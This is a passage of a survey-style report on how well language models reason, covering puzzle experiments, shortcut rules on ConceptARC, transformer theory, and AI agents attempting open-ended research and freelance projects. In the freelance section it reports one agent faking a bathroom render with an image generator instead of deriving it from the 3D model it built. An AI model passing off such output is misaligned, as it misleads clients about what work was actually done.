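3. The model never repairs a mistake.

Lawsen objects that such calculations ignore a model's ability to notice its limits and adapt. A model will do better than pⁿ if it finds and undoes some of its errors, or if its errors are concentrated in certain attempts. For example, if half of all attempts follow a sound method perfectly and the other half go wrong immediately, the success rate stays at 50% however long the puzzle gets. A model will do worse than pⁿ if it becomes less reliable as its output gets longer.

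Apple's figures don't fit a constant error rate per move. A first mistake around move 50 with eight disks suggests an error rate of about 2% per move. At that rate, Claude would have solved the five-disk puzzle in only about 53% of attempts, but it solved it almost every time. It also sometimes failed before move 50 with twelve disks, even though it got past move 100 with ten. The rule for choosing the next move is the same at every size, so a system that applied it equally reliably at every size would not produce these results. With 25 attempts per size, some of this variation may be chance, but the gap between 53% and nearly 100% is too large for that.

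Compounding error also doesn't explain why the models reasoned less as they approached the collapse. The formula gives the chance that all the moves are right, not the number of moves the model writes. A model that followed the method but occasionally slipped would write more as the puzzle grew.

Lawsen argues that the model stops because the answer would be too long. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest that the model implicitly detects that a task is beyond its ability. Training may also contribute. With the method used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model learns nothing from a question when every attempt at it fails, so this kind of training may never reward long work on problems the model cannot solve. The puzzle experiments do not show which of these explanations are correct.

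Any guarantee about such a model must specify the length of the task as well as its type. Testing Claude only on five disks would have given a failure rate close to zero, which would have been no guide to its performance on ten.

### Puzzle tests from 2026

Newer models get much further before they fail. DeepSeek-R1 could no longer solve Apple's version of Blocks World with 30 blocks. In 2025, Corrêa and colleagues found that leading models such as GPT-5 could produce valid plans for up to 477 blocks, with some plans 1,194 steps long (cited in Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026, *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*).

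Bohnet and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, tested Google's own Gemini 3 Pro on a related task. The model had to dig certain goal blocks out of towers of five to eight blocks and build a new tower from them, with one goal block in each old tower. Removing a block that covers a goal block takes two actions, and so does placing each goal block after the first. If d(b) is the number of blocks on top of goal block b, and there are g goal blocks, the shortest plan has

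C = Σ 2d(b) + 2(g − 1)

actions, which comes to roughly 750 for 100 goal blocks. Gemini found plans of the shortest possible length with more than 100 goal blocks, while LAMA, a conventional planning program, ran into trouble at about 25.

The researchers also rewrote the task as an abstract graph, with no mention of blocks or towers, to make it harder for the model to rely on memorised block puzzles. Gemini still found shortest plans, although it began to fail occasionally at around 90 goal blocks and failed consistently after 150. So the model wasn't simply recalling solutions to familiar puzzles.

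However, only about 58% of Gemini's plans were valid across the whole range, from 4 to 220 goal blocks. Bohnet and colleagues write that successful plans stayed at the shortest possible length, but this is inconsistent with their report that Gemini solved only 21% of the problems optimally. When each tower held two goal blocks instead of one, the share of valid plans stayed the same but the share of optimal ones fell to 10%. Gemini seems to have a good method for goal blocks that it can fetch independently, and a less efficient one for blocks that get in each other's way.

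A simpler task makes it easier to see how errors grow with the length of an argument. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks*, gave models a random list of equalities between variables and asked whether two of the variables were equal. For example, a₁ = a₂ and a₂ = a₃ imply that a₁ = a₃. In the main comparison, the longest lists had 144 variables.

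DeepSeek-V3.2 without written reasoning got more than 90% of the answers wrong in its worst setting. With reasoning switched on, its worst error rate was about 1%, the same as GPT-5-mini's. Without reasoning, the model's error rate rose with the number of equalities in the chain joining two variables, from about 4% for one to 58% for two and 85% for three. The last figure is worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question. Any two variables joined by a chain of equalities are equal, so the model must usually have answered no.

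Explaining the rules of equality or adding worked examples barely helped DeepSeek-V3.2 when it ran without reasoning. Describing the variables as points in a graph did help, although the logic was the same.

Written reasoning did not remove the effect of length. DeepSeek-R1's error rate rose from about 0.04% for chains of three equalities to 0.78% for chains of seven. If every link carried the same risk, the rate at seven would be only about 0.09%. The model may become less reliable per link as chains grow, or the number of links may understate the work, because the model also has to find the right chain among the others. With 200 variables, R1's error rate exceeded 10% in the hardest settings, even when each list came with just one question.

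Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on nine families of puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube, at increasing levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of the tests and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%. Success fell most sharply between the third and fourth levels.

Ability on one puzzle did not predict ability on another. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the only model to solve the hardest level of Rubik's Cube, but it did badly on several other puzzles. Only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking solved even the easiest level of Sudoku.

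The sharp drops don't establish that the models rely on brittle, task-specific tricks. As the table above shows, a system that applies the correct algorithm with a small, constant error rate also fails abruptly when the number of steps doubles at each level. Utsho and colleagues read the drops as a sign of such tricks because they expected genuine algorithmic reasoning to get worse gradually and pattern matching to fail abruptly. The uneven results across puzzles are better evidence for their view, but the researchers don't state how many attempts each model made at each level, so some of the apparent limits may rest on very few answers. They also rejected any answer not in the required format, even if the reasoning was sound.

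Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI has said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have this problem. The 2026 studies can't confirm or refute this, because the OpenAI models they tested, GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5-mini, came out before GPT-5.5. Bubeck works for the company that makes the models, so his claim needs independent support before anyone relies on it.

Newer models may well solve every puzzle of the sizes Apple used, since they have improved so much on similar tasks. But a model that gets each move right with probability 0.9999 would solve the ten-disk puzzle 90% of the time and the twelve-disk puzzle 66% of the time, and still fail 96% of the time at fifteen disks. Success at Apple's sizes would therefore show only that the point of failure had moved to larger puzzles. A proper replication would run the newer models without code execution, increase the puzzle size until the answer no longer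 fits within the output limit, and record where the first wrong move occurs. It would also need many more than 25 attempts per size to measure reliability this high.

### What written steps make possible

Theory explains why written reasoning matters so much for tasks like the equality puzzle. Language models use a type of network called a transformer, which passes its input through a fixed number of layers. A transformer can do many operations in parallel within each layer, but the number it can do in sequence before producing the next token is the same for easy and hard questions.

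In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer that answers immediately, and stores its numbers with realistic precision, can compute only a limited class of functions called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve when their gates can take majority votes and their size grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Most experts believe, though nobody has proved, that TC⁰ excludes some simple problems, such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph, which is the equality puzzle in another form.

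Written steps let a model do more work in sequence. It can write that a₁ = a₃, use this to conclude that a₁ = a₇, and continue one link at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much such steps add to what a transformer can compute on an input of length n in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023).

- If the number of steps grows only like log n, the model gains little.
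- If it grows in proportion to n, a slightly modified transformer can imitate any finite-state machine, a device that reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers which of a fixed number of states it is in.
- If it can grow like any fixed power of n, such a transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a power of n.

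These theorems describe what some setting of the weights could do as inputs grow without limit, not which setting training will find. DeepSeek-V3.2 without written reasoning failed on more than half of the chains with two links, even though a transformer with only a few layers can be designed to join two links. The limits in the theorems therefore can't explain that failure. The network was large enough to carry out the method, but it had not learned in training to apply it to these questions.

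The same distinction applies to models that write out their reasoning. A transformer that can write enough steps can follow the recursive method for the Tower of Hanoi, because working out the next move from the current position takes little computation. Yet the models Apple tested failed at eight or nine disks even when the prompt included the method. If the problems in training are mostly short, a rule that works only on short problems can get almost as much reward as the general method.

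## Do correct answers rest on general concepts or on shortcuts?

A rule that works only on short problems is a shortcut, and testing on longer problems reveals it. Other shortcuts are harder to catch because they give the right answer on every test input. One way to look for them is to ask the solver to state its rule as well as its answer.

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, did this with ConceptARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. The team is mainly from the Santa Fe Institute and includes Melanie Mitchell. The puzzles follow the format of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet created in 2019 and which later led to ARC-AGI-3. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC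 has ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", and each puzzle has three test grids. The researchers count each test grid as a task, for a total of 480.

The study tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on the tasks. In the text version, the grid is a block of digits from 0 to 9, with one digit for each colour. In the image version, the grid is a picture. The human results come from an earlier study, in which people also saw pictures. Both the models and the people had one attempt per task and wrote down their rule in ordinary language.

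Members of the team then sorted the rules by hand into three classes:

- **Intended:** the rule uses the concept that the puzzle's designers had in mind.
- **Unintended:** the rule fits all the demonstrations but uses some other pattern.
- **Incorrect:** the rule does not fit the demonstrations.

This takes judgement, but when four people classified the same 192 rules independently, any two of them agreed about 85% of the time.

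### Removing the top and bottom objects

In one task, the solver has to remove the highest and lowest objects in the grid and keep the rest. One participant stated this rule exactly, and Claude stated it in slightly different words. The rule o3 gave, deleting every object of the smallest size, did not fit all the demonstrations.

Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes from smallest to largest, break ties by lowest colour code, and remove the first two. This fits the demonstrations because the top and bottom shapes happen to come first in that order, but it gave the wrong output on the test grid. The rule also depends on colour codes, which are arbitrary labels. If the researchers had written blue as 7 instead of 1, the picture would be the same, yet the rule might remove different shapes. It would also fail if the largest shape were at the top.

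A shortcut can also produce the right output. In another task, the solver has to pick the middle colour of a row. Claude's rule was to find the colour codes that appear least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This gives the correct answer, 4, for the row 2, 4, 9, but it also gives 4 for the row 4, 9, 2, where the middle colour is 9. Claude got the test grid right, so its score doesn't show that the rule was wrong.

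### When accuracy is too high and when it is too low

At medium reasoning effort and without other software, o3 produced the right grid for 77.1% of tasks presented as text and 5.6% of those presented as images. Gemini scored 66.0% and 4.2%, and Claude 60.2% and 5.2%. People scored 73%, slightly below o3's score on text.

The researchers classified all three models' rules only in runs where the models could also write and run Python code. The table covers tasks with a correct grid.

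| Solver | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People, images | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

Without Python, the shares for o3 on text were 68.4%, 22.4% and 9.2%. More than a quarter of its correct grids came with a rule other than the intended one, compared with about 7% for people.

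The human figure is uncertain because nearly a fifth of the human rules were missing or too unclear to classify. If none of those people had the intended rule in mind, the human share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's 27% with Python. That is unlikely, since a person may have the right idea and describe it badly, but the data don't rule it out. People also never saw the digits, and they might have used patterns in them if they had. Beger and colleagues accept this, but they object to treating a high score on the digits as proof of humanlike abstraction.

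Competence on these puzzles means finding the intended concept, so the share of all tasks where a model gives the intended rule is a better measure than the share where it gives a correct grid. The next table compares the two, again with Python. The intended-rule shares for text are calculated from the researchers' percentages for correct and incorrect grids.

| Model | Text: correct grid | Text: intended rule | Images: correct grid | Images: intended rule |
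|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

On text tasks, accuracy overstates the competence of o3 and Gemini by 14 to 18 percentage points, because shortcuts often give the right grid. It does not overstate Claude's competence. Claude produced the intended rule for about 30% of the text tasks it got wrong. Without Python, its score rises from 60.2% to 72.5% if correct grids in the wrong format count.

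On images, accuracy understates the competence of all three models. They often recognised the concept but misread the picture, for example by getting the grid size wrong. A single wrong cell makes an answer incorrect. The team found such visual errors in about half of o3's image tasks and three-quarters of Gemini's. Python helped o3 because the model could use image-processing software to read the grid. Without Python, o3 stated the intended rule for about 30% of the image tasks but drew the right grid for only 5.6%.

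The rule a model states may not be the method it used to produce the grid. The grid matched the stated rule in more than 90% of cases in every setting the team checked, so the rule is a reasonable guide to the method. However, when the intended rule and a shortcut give the same grid, a match does not show which one the model used.

The models also changed their rules between runs. When the team ran 48 text tasks three times, a model's three rules for a task all fell into the same class only about 55% of the time. Across four text runs at different settings, o3 stated the intended rule at least once for 86% of the 480 tasks. So for most tasks, o3 could find the intended rule but did not reliably choose it over others that fit the demonstrations. Those other rules are not mistakes in themselves, and whether they reflect a different kind of understanding is a separate question.

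### Ten test grids for every rule

A shortcut is less likely to succeed on ten test grids than on one. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generated 1,600 new puzzles for the same 16 concepts. Each puzzle has three demonstrations and ten test grids. Reviewers corrected the faulty puzzles, and a second audit found only four more. The team then tested eight reasoning models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. These are not the strongest models of 2026.

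The best of them, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the test grids. It solved at least one of the ten grids for 93.2% of puzzles, but all ten for only 23.2%.

If the model had the same chance of success on every grid and its errors were independent, it would solve all ten grids of a puzzle with probability 0.635¹⁰, or about 1%, and fail all ten about once in 24,000 puzzles. It actually solved all ten more than 20 times as often as that and failed all ten on nearly 7% of puzzles. Its errors therefore cluster by puzzle, so it is more likely to solve one grid if it solved another from the same puzzle.

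At the opposite extreme, a model would either apply a puzzle's rule perfectly or never succeed. With the same average, it would solve all ten grids for 63.5% of puzzles and none for the rest. Qwen3.5-27B lies between these extremes. On about 70% of puzzles, it solved some but not all of the ten grids, averaging nearly six.

A shortcut that works on some grids would produce such mixed results, but so would making mistakes in applying the right rule. A model that knew the rule and applied it correctly 90% of the time would solve all ten grids in only 35% of cases. The 23.2% therefore doesn't measure how many of the rules the model found. The clustering may also partly reflect differences in puzzle difficulty, for instance if some puzzles have larger grids. Classifying the models' rules would have helped separate these explanations, but Mondorf and colleagues did not do this.

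Another of their experiments suggests that too few demonstrations are part of the problem. They trained VARC, a small network that is not a language model, from scratch on the demonstrations. With three demonstrations per puzzle, it solved 17.6% of the test grids, and it solved all ten grids for 2% of puzzles. With 24 per puzzle, it solved 77.4% of the grids, and all ten for 58.3% of puzzles. If errors at that accuracy were independent, it would have solved all ten for only about 8% of puzzles, so VARC had come much closer to either learning a puzzle's rule or not learning it at all. Three demonstrations often fit several patterns, and more demonstrations rule out the shortcuts. But VARC learns by adjusting its weights to each puzzle, so the result may not carry over to a language model that only reads the demonstrations.

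Qwen3.5-27B scored 86.7% on the original ConceptARC, which has been public since 2023, compared with 63.5% on the new puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues think the new puzzles are no harder and suspect that the old ones were in some models' training data. They based their judgment of difficulty on their own review, not on human scores. Presentation also changed. Counting puzzles in the original usually require separate bars, while the new ones require stripes drawn over the grid, and the model's score on counting puzzles fell from 91% to 33%. Memorisation may explain some of the overall drop, but probably not all of it.

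### How the models group puzzles internally

Mondorf and colleagues also examined what the networks compute as they read a puzzle. Each layer of a network represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. The researchers recorded this list at the end of the third demonstration and averaged it over eight sets of demonstrations for the same puzzle. Each puzzle involves an operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects. The researchers measured how often a puzzle's list was closer to that of another puzzle with the same operation than to that of a puzzle with a different one. By chance, this would happen 50% of the time.

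In Qwen3.5-27B, the figure for operations rose to 73.4% in one of the later layers. In the same layer, it was 64.5% for concepts such as "inside and outside". When the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike, the figure for operations fell slightly, to 71.6%, while measurements of the grids' appearance alone gave 60%. Visual similarity therefore does not explain most of the grouping. Three other models showed a similar pattern.

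These groupings suggest that a model represents "move this" in a similar way across puzzles with different rules and layouts, rather than having only a separate trick for each puzzle. But the grouping is far from perfect, and it matches what happens to the objects more closely than it matches the spatial concepts ConceptARC was meant to test. The evidence is also correlational, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the grouping to solve the puzzle. To test this, the researchers suggest altering a representation and checking whether the model then applies a different operation.

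### Altered problems

Another way to detect shortcuts is to change a problem without changing its logic. In 2024, GSM-Symbolic used templates to produce variants of mathematics problems, and small changes lowered the accuracy of the models of the time. Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones also lose accuracy on altered problems.

Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits in ARC puzzles with symbols such as ! and &. GPT-5.2's score, averaged over two runs, fell from 79% to 65% on the original ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The puzzles were otherwise the same, so a solver that treated the digits as labels should have done equally well. The researchers conclude that the model has adapted too closely to the usual digits. Symbols may also be harder to process for other reasons, such as how the software splits them into tokens. The model still kept more than four-fifths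 of its ARC-AGI-1 score, so most of that ability did not depend on the digits.

A person who understands a rule can use it in more than one way. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested whether models could use the rule behind each of 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in five ways. Each model had to write a program that carries out the rule, judge whether five pairs of grids follow it, make a new example, repair a broken example and work back from an output to a possible input. Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 88% of the puzzles in the ordinary way but passed all five tests on 38%. Kimi K2.5 solved 63% and passed all five tests on 39%. Across five models, the gap between the two rates ranged from 25 to 52 percentage points. No model passed all five tests on more than 8% of 50 new puzzles that the team made by hand.

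Some of the drop comes from requiring five passes, since a model that independently passes each test 90% of the time passes all five only 59% of the time. To measure the effect of varying the tests, the researchers took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every test. Giving the model each of the five tests once exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, while repeating a single test five times exposed one in 20.2%. Without the test that asks for a new example, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. Repeating the same kind of test would therefore have exposed most of these failures, which is evidence of inconsistency more than of a missing concept.

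*PotARCin* also reports that when a model had written a correct program but failed another test, its wrong answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time. A low figure is expected, because a wrong answer has to disagree with a program that is right on every grid. If all the programs were perfect, the figure would be zero. The models also took each test in a fresh session, without access to their program. The result does show that a model can write down the right rule in one session and break it in another. The team mostly ran the models at low reasoning effort. It did not run a formal study with people, so it is unclear how many people would pass all five tests.

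### The retrieval hypothesis

One explanation of why language models do well on familiar problems and worse on altered ones is that they perform what Subbarao Kambhampati calls "approximate retrieval." *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) contrasts this with a database, which returns exactly what someone stored in it. A language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word, so it may blend pieces of many texts and is not guaranteed to reproduce any of them. In Kambhampati's view, this accounts for both the new ideas and the false statements that models produce.

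If correct answers rest on shortcuts, a model's success should depend on how closely a problem resembles its training text. Kambhampati's group tested this with planning problems. GPT-4 produced correct plans for about 30% of their Blocks World problems, but its accuracy fell sharply when the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects, which leaves the logic unchanged. Conventional planning programs could still solve the disguised versions.

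Later evidence is mixed. GPT-5.2 did modestly worse with unfamiliar symbols, which fits the prediction, but Gemini 3 Pro still found the shortest plans when researchers rewrote a block puzzle as an abstract graph. Mondorf and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which Kharlapenko and colleagues tested QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, on planning problems with disguised names. As the model reasoned, it developed internal representations of the actions that matched across different wordings, and experiments that altered these representations indicated that they helped it solve the problems. Reasoning models may therefore partly overcome the kind of disguised wording that caused GPT-4 to fail.

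Kambhampati has since extended the hypothesis to reasoning models. He told Quanta Magazine that a model can absorb many examples of what the steps look like and combine them into a plausible result, which can then be checked, without having to learn a general procedure. This would explain why reasoning models have improved most in mathematics and programming, and why they fail beyond a certain number of steps. But training that rewards checkable answers should improve performance most on checkable tasks whether it teaches retrieval or reasoning, so the pattern of progress is not evidence for either account over the other.

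The unit distance proof is consistent with the hypothesis, which allows for new combinations of familiar material, but it counts against Kambhampati by one of his own standards. He wrote in 2024 that finding a shortcut is not reasoning unless the solver can establish from first principles that its guess is correct. A valid proof establishes this, however it was produced.

Kambhampati also argued in 2024 that even if extra training on planning problems improved a model's plans, the training would only have turned planning into retrieval from memory. By that argument, no improvement after training could be evidence against his view. His prediction that models lose accuracy when names are disguised is easier to test. If newer models no longer show this loss on problems too new to be in their training text, the hypothesis will have lost its main support. If the loss persists however capable models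 become, high scores on familiar problems will remain a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar ones.

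## How well do they reason on tasks without a clear test of correctness?

Much professional work, unlike proofs, puzzles and coloured grids, has neither an agreed answer nor a procedure that can check one. A client, a judge or a research funder has to decide whether the work is good, and others in the same role might reasonably disagree. This makes it hard to measure how well AI systems do such work, and equally hard to train them for it.

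### What makes a task ill-defined

The classic account comes from Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped found AI research. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, lists six features of a well-structured problem. In simpler words, they are:

1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a machine could apply it.
2. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between.
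3. The solver can represent every move that it might make or consider.
4. The solver can express anything it may learn about the problem in those same terms.
5. If the problem involves the outside world, the solver's model predicts the effect of each move with complete accuracy.
6. All of this takes a practicable amount of computation and search.

A problem is ill-structured, or ill-defined, to the extent that it lacks these features. The Tower of Hanoi with five disks has all of them. Suppose instead that a doctoral student has to choose a research question about sleep. No procedure can test whether a question is a good one, and her supervisors may disagree. Nobody can list all the candidate questions, because she may think of a better one next month. Some moves, such as reading a review article, are obvious, but others, such as borrowing a method from economics, become available only when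 she thinks of them. A pilot study may turn up something she can't describe in her original terms. She also can't predict exactly what an experiment will show.

Simon gives the example of an architect designing a house. The architect divides the job into fairly well-structured problems, such as designing a heating system that keeps the rooms at 70°F when it is −5°F outside. Simon calls design work like this well structured "in the small" and ill structured "in the large". The student also divides her problem when she moves from asking what to study to asking how many volunteers she needs to detect an effect of a given size. The difficulty is in choosing the parts and making them fit together, because a later decision can undo an earlier one.

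Simon denied that there is a real boundary between the two kinds of problem. Even a search for a proof in formal logic can lack the fourth feature, because the solver may need an idea from outside the original formulation. For example, a program can check the proof for the unit distance problem, but the proof uses a sequence of growing number systems that nothing in Erdős's question suggested. Some tasks therefore have a clear test but no given method, and others lack the test too.

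He also argued that AI would need no new kind of process for ill-structured problems. A program that solves the well-structured parts would be enough, if a large memory kept supplying it with new constraints and options. Reed, a psychologist who re-examined this claim after more than 40 years of further research, agreed that the same principles apply to all problems, though differently as problems become less structured. The argument makes it plausible that a machine could do such work, but it isn't evidence that current systems do it well.

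### Why practice on checkable answers may not carry over

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, someone has already chosen the question, knows that it has an answer and has decided when the task is complete. The model gets no direct practice in choosing questions, deciding what evidence would answer them or giving up on a bad approach. It may still learn habits that help, such as trying special cases. Several studies have found that training on mathematics, code or games improves scores on other reasoning benchmarks. But those benchmarks have answer keys, so they can't measure whether the habits also help on tasks without one.

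Pang and Wang (2026) found in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* that a good habit can fail to carry over even between tasks in the same format. They gave a model an output y and the code of a function f that turns one string of digits into another. The model had to find several inputs x for which f(x) = y.

Suppose f replaces each digit of a string x with its remainder after division by 5, and the result, y, is 1302. The first digit of x must be 1 or 6, the second 3 or 8, the third 0 or 5, and the last 2 or 7, which gives 16 solutions. Pang and Wang call this method derivation. The alternative is enumeration, guessing whole strings until some work. A wrong guess eliminates one of the 10,000 four-digit strings, while working out the first digit eliminates 8,000. There are ten billion ten-digit strings, so enumeration is hopeless at that length unless solutions are common.

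The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on 18 such functions. The outputs had four to six digits, and each task asked for two solutions. On six new functions with the same settings, the model used derivation in 85% of its attempts and scored about 90%. Pang and Wang then made the tasks harder in four ways:

- They asked for three to six solutions.
- They lengthened the outputs to between six and ten digits.
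- They made both changes together.
- They used functions whose outputs differ in length from their inputs.

Accuracy stayed above 80% when the model was only asked for more solutions, but fell to 6% on the functions that change the length. On that set and the two remaining ones, the model used derivation less than half the time. Most failures occurred because the model listed strings until it ran out of tokens. The model had learned a sound method and then abandoned it, which is different from succeeding in training through a shortcut.

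Changing the training tasks largely fixed this. Pang and Wang mixed in an equal number of tasks with one-to-one functions, where each output has exactly one input, such as adding 3 to each digit and ignoring the carry. Although these tasks look less like the hard test sets, because they ask for a single answer, adding them almost doubled the use of derivation and greatly improved accuracy on the hard sets. According to the researchers, certainty about each digit encourages the model to work step by step. The collapse therefore came from the training tasks, not from an inherent limit of rewarding final answers.

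The experiment tested one small model, and another AI model sorted its attempts, counting everything except pure guessing as derivation. All the tasks had checkable answers, so the experiment doesn't measure performance on ill-defined work. But if a method can fail to carry over from training when only the length or the number of answers changes, it may not transfer to tasks with no answer key either.

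### Research questions without an answer key

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on work much like the doctoral student's. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act repeatedly, for example by running programs, searching the web and reading the results. The team gave the agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect distribution shift in models that make predictions from tables of data. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the findings.

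Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and graphics processors for experiments. Each had to write a paper good enough for the conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would any submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. In an earlier survey of the team's collaborators, nine of the 11 who answered this question had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas, but the authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

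The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within the first 14 hours, mostly based on small or artificial tests. With more than four days left, it began to argue that no detector of the kind it was looking for could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, objected that a few failed signals do not show that every signal will fail.

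The agents could also send drafts to a reviewer that ran on the same model, and in 15 rounds it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the faults that the human authors later found, but mixed them with minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. They also gave too much weight to an outside reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

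In Simon's terms, the agents could solve the well-structured parts but chose those parts badly. They also forgot instructions, exceeded the page limit and misjudged how much time they had, which could happen on any long task. Lack of resources probably doesn't explain the poor choices, since both agents left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When the team repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, that agent spent its money in just over two days but showed most of the same weaknesses.

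Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and had already answered the same questions in their own way. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report failure instead, which may have pushed one of them towards a negative result. Some of the lead researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon automate AI research. No person attempted the same questions in six days, and the original authors had spent months on them, so the experiment compares the agents with the standard of a conference, not with what a researcher could do under the same limits.

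Epoch AI has since tested six newer models on 11 tasks from its own work. Each model had one attempt at each task, with roughly the information a new employee would get. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, but no model reliably met Epoch AI's standards. The leading models were strongest on well-defined tasks such as programming and data analysis, and fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting results.

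The same models did both kinds of task, so this is better evidence that open-endedness causes trouble than a single low score would be. But the tasks were few, and the open-ended ones may have been harder in other ways. The results may also soon be out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

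### Long investigations with a stated scoring rule

*Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026) also tests agents on scientific reasoning, but in simulated investigations. The agent runs experiments within a budget, for example to find a fault in a circuit, then commits to an answer, which a program compares with the hidden truth. The longest investigations are campaigns of eight or more linked questions about one system, and the agent can't change an answer after committing to it.

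GPT-6.1 Sol solved eight of 14 such campaigns, compared with 13 for an ideal solver. The ideal solver is a program that tracks every hypothesis still consistent with the evidence and chooses the experiment that best separates them.

These campaigns are long but well defined, since the agent sees the complete scoring rule at every turn, including how close a numerical answer has to be. If each campaign had exactly eight stages with equal and independent chances of success, GPT-6.1 Sol's result would correspond to about a 93% chance of success at each stage, and the ideal solver's to about 99%. The gap between them may therefore come largely from small errors adding up.

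A model's performance also depends on how much reasoning it is allowed to write. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheaper model, solved 32 of 84 difficult tasks at its usual effort with a limit of about 16,000 tokens per call. At maximum effort with a limit of about 393,000, it solved 57, compared with 79 for the ideal solver. The lower score was largely due to restrictions on how the model was used, but someone who saw only that score would have blamed its reasoning.

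Lorup's results do bear on one part of open-ended research, the choice of experiments. In some of the simulated worlds, running every allowed experiment in a fixed order gives an agent enough evidence for the answer. But in the worlds where the agent has to discover a hidden rule, this was enough for only 2% to 28% of the standard tasks, even with ideal analysis. GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 45 standard tasks in its trial, so a leading model seems able to choose informative experiments when someone else has fixed the goal and the possible answers. Epoch AI's researchers had left more of these decisions to the models.

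### Freelance and professional work

Paid work offers a larger sample. In *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of real freelance projects, the best agent at the time completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects in fields such as architecture, product design and video animation. Half of them took a professional more than 11.5 hours. People compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

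According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 has since succeeded on 15.8% of projects, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best rate rose sixfold in less than a year, but Claude Fable 5 still failed about five in six projects.

It isn't clear that those failures happened because the tasks were ill-defined. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) examined this benchmark and two other tests of professional work, APEX-Agents and OpenAI's GDPval. They found the tasks well-defined and fairly self-contained. Each freelance project comes with a written brief and all the necessary files, and Scale AI left out work that requires talking to the client. Simon's architect learns much of what the house should be like from such conversations. The standard for judging the work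 is still ill-defined, since no program can decide whether an engagement ring is well designed.

Many of the failures came from a lack of practical skill. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model and used an image generator to fake the picture that should have come from the model. Agents did not succeed less often on work that took professionals longer, so the length of the work doesn't explain the failures. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

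The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports an even lower result. The best model, Claude Fable 5, fully solved only 3% of 91 tasks. Weaker models overlooked files or produced unusable work, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details they could find only by combining several sources.

Full marks are a strict standard for a task with many requirements, because a single miss means failure. A missed detail is also an error that a reader can identify. The 3% figure is therefore better evidence about how thorough the systems are than about how well they judge where no standard exists.

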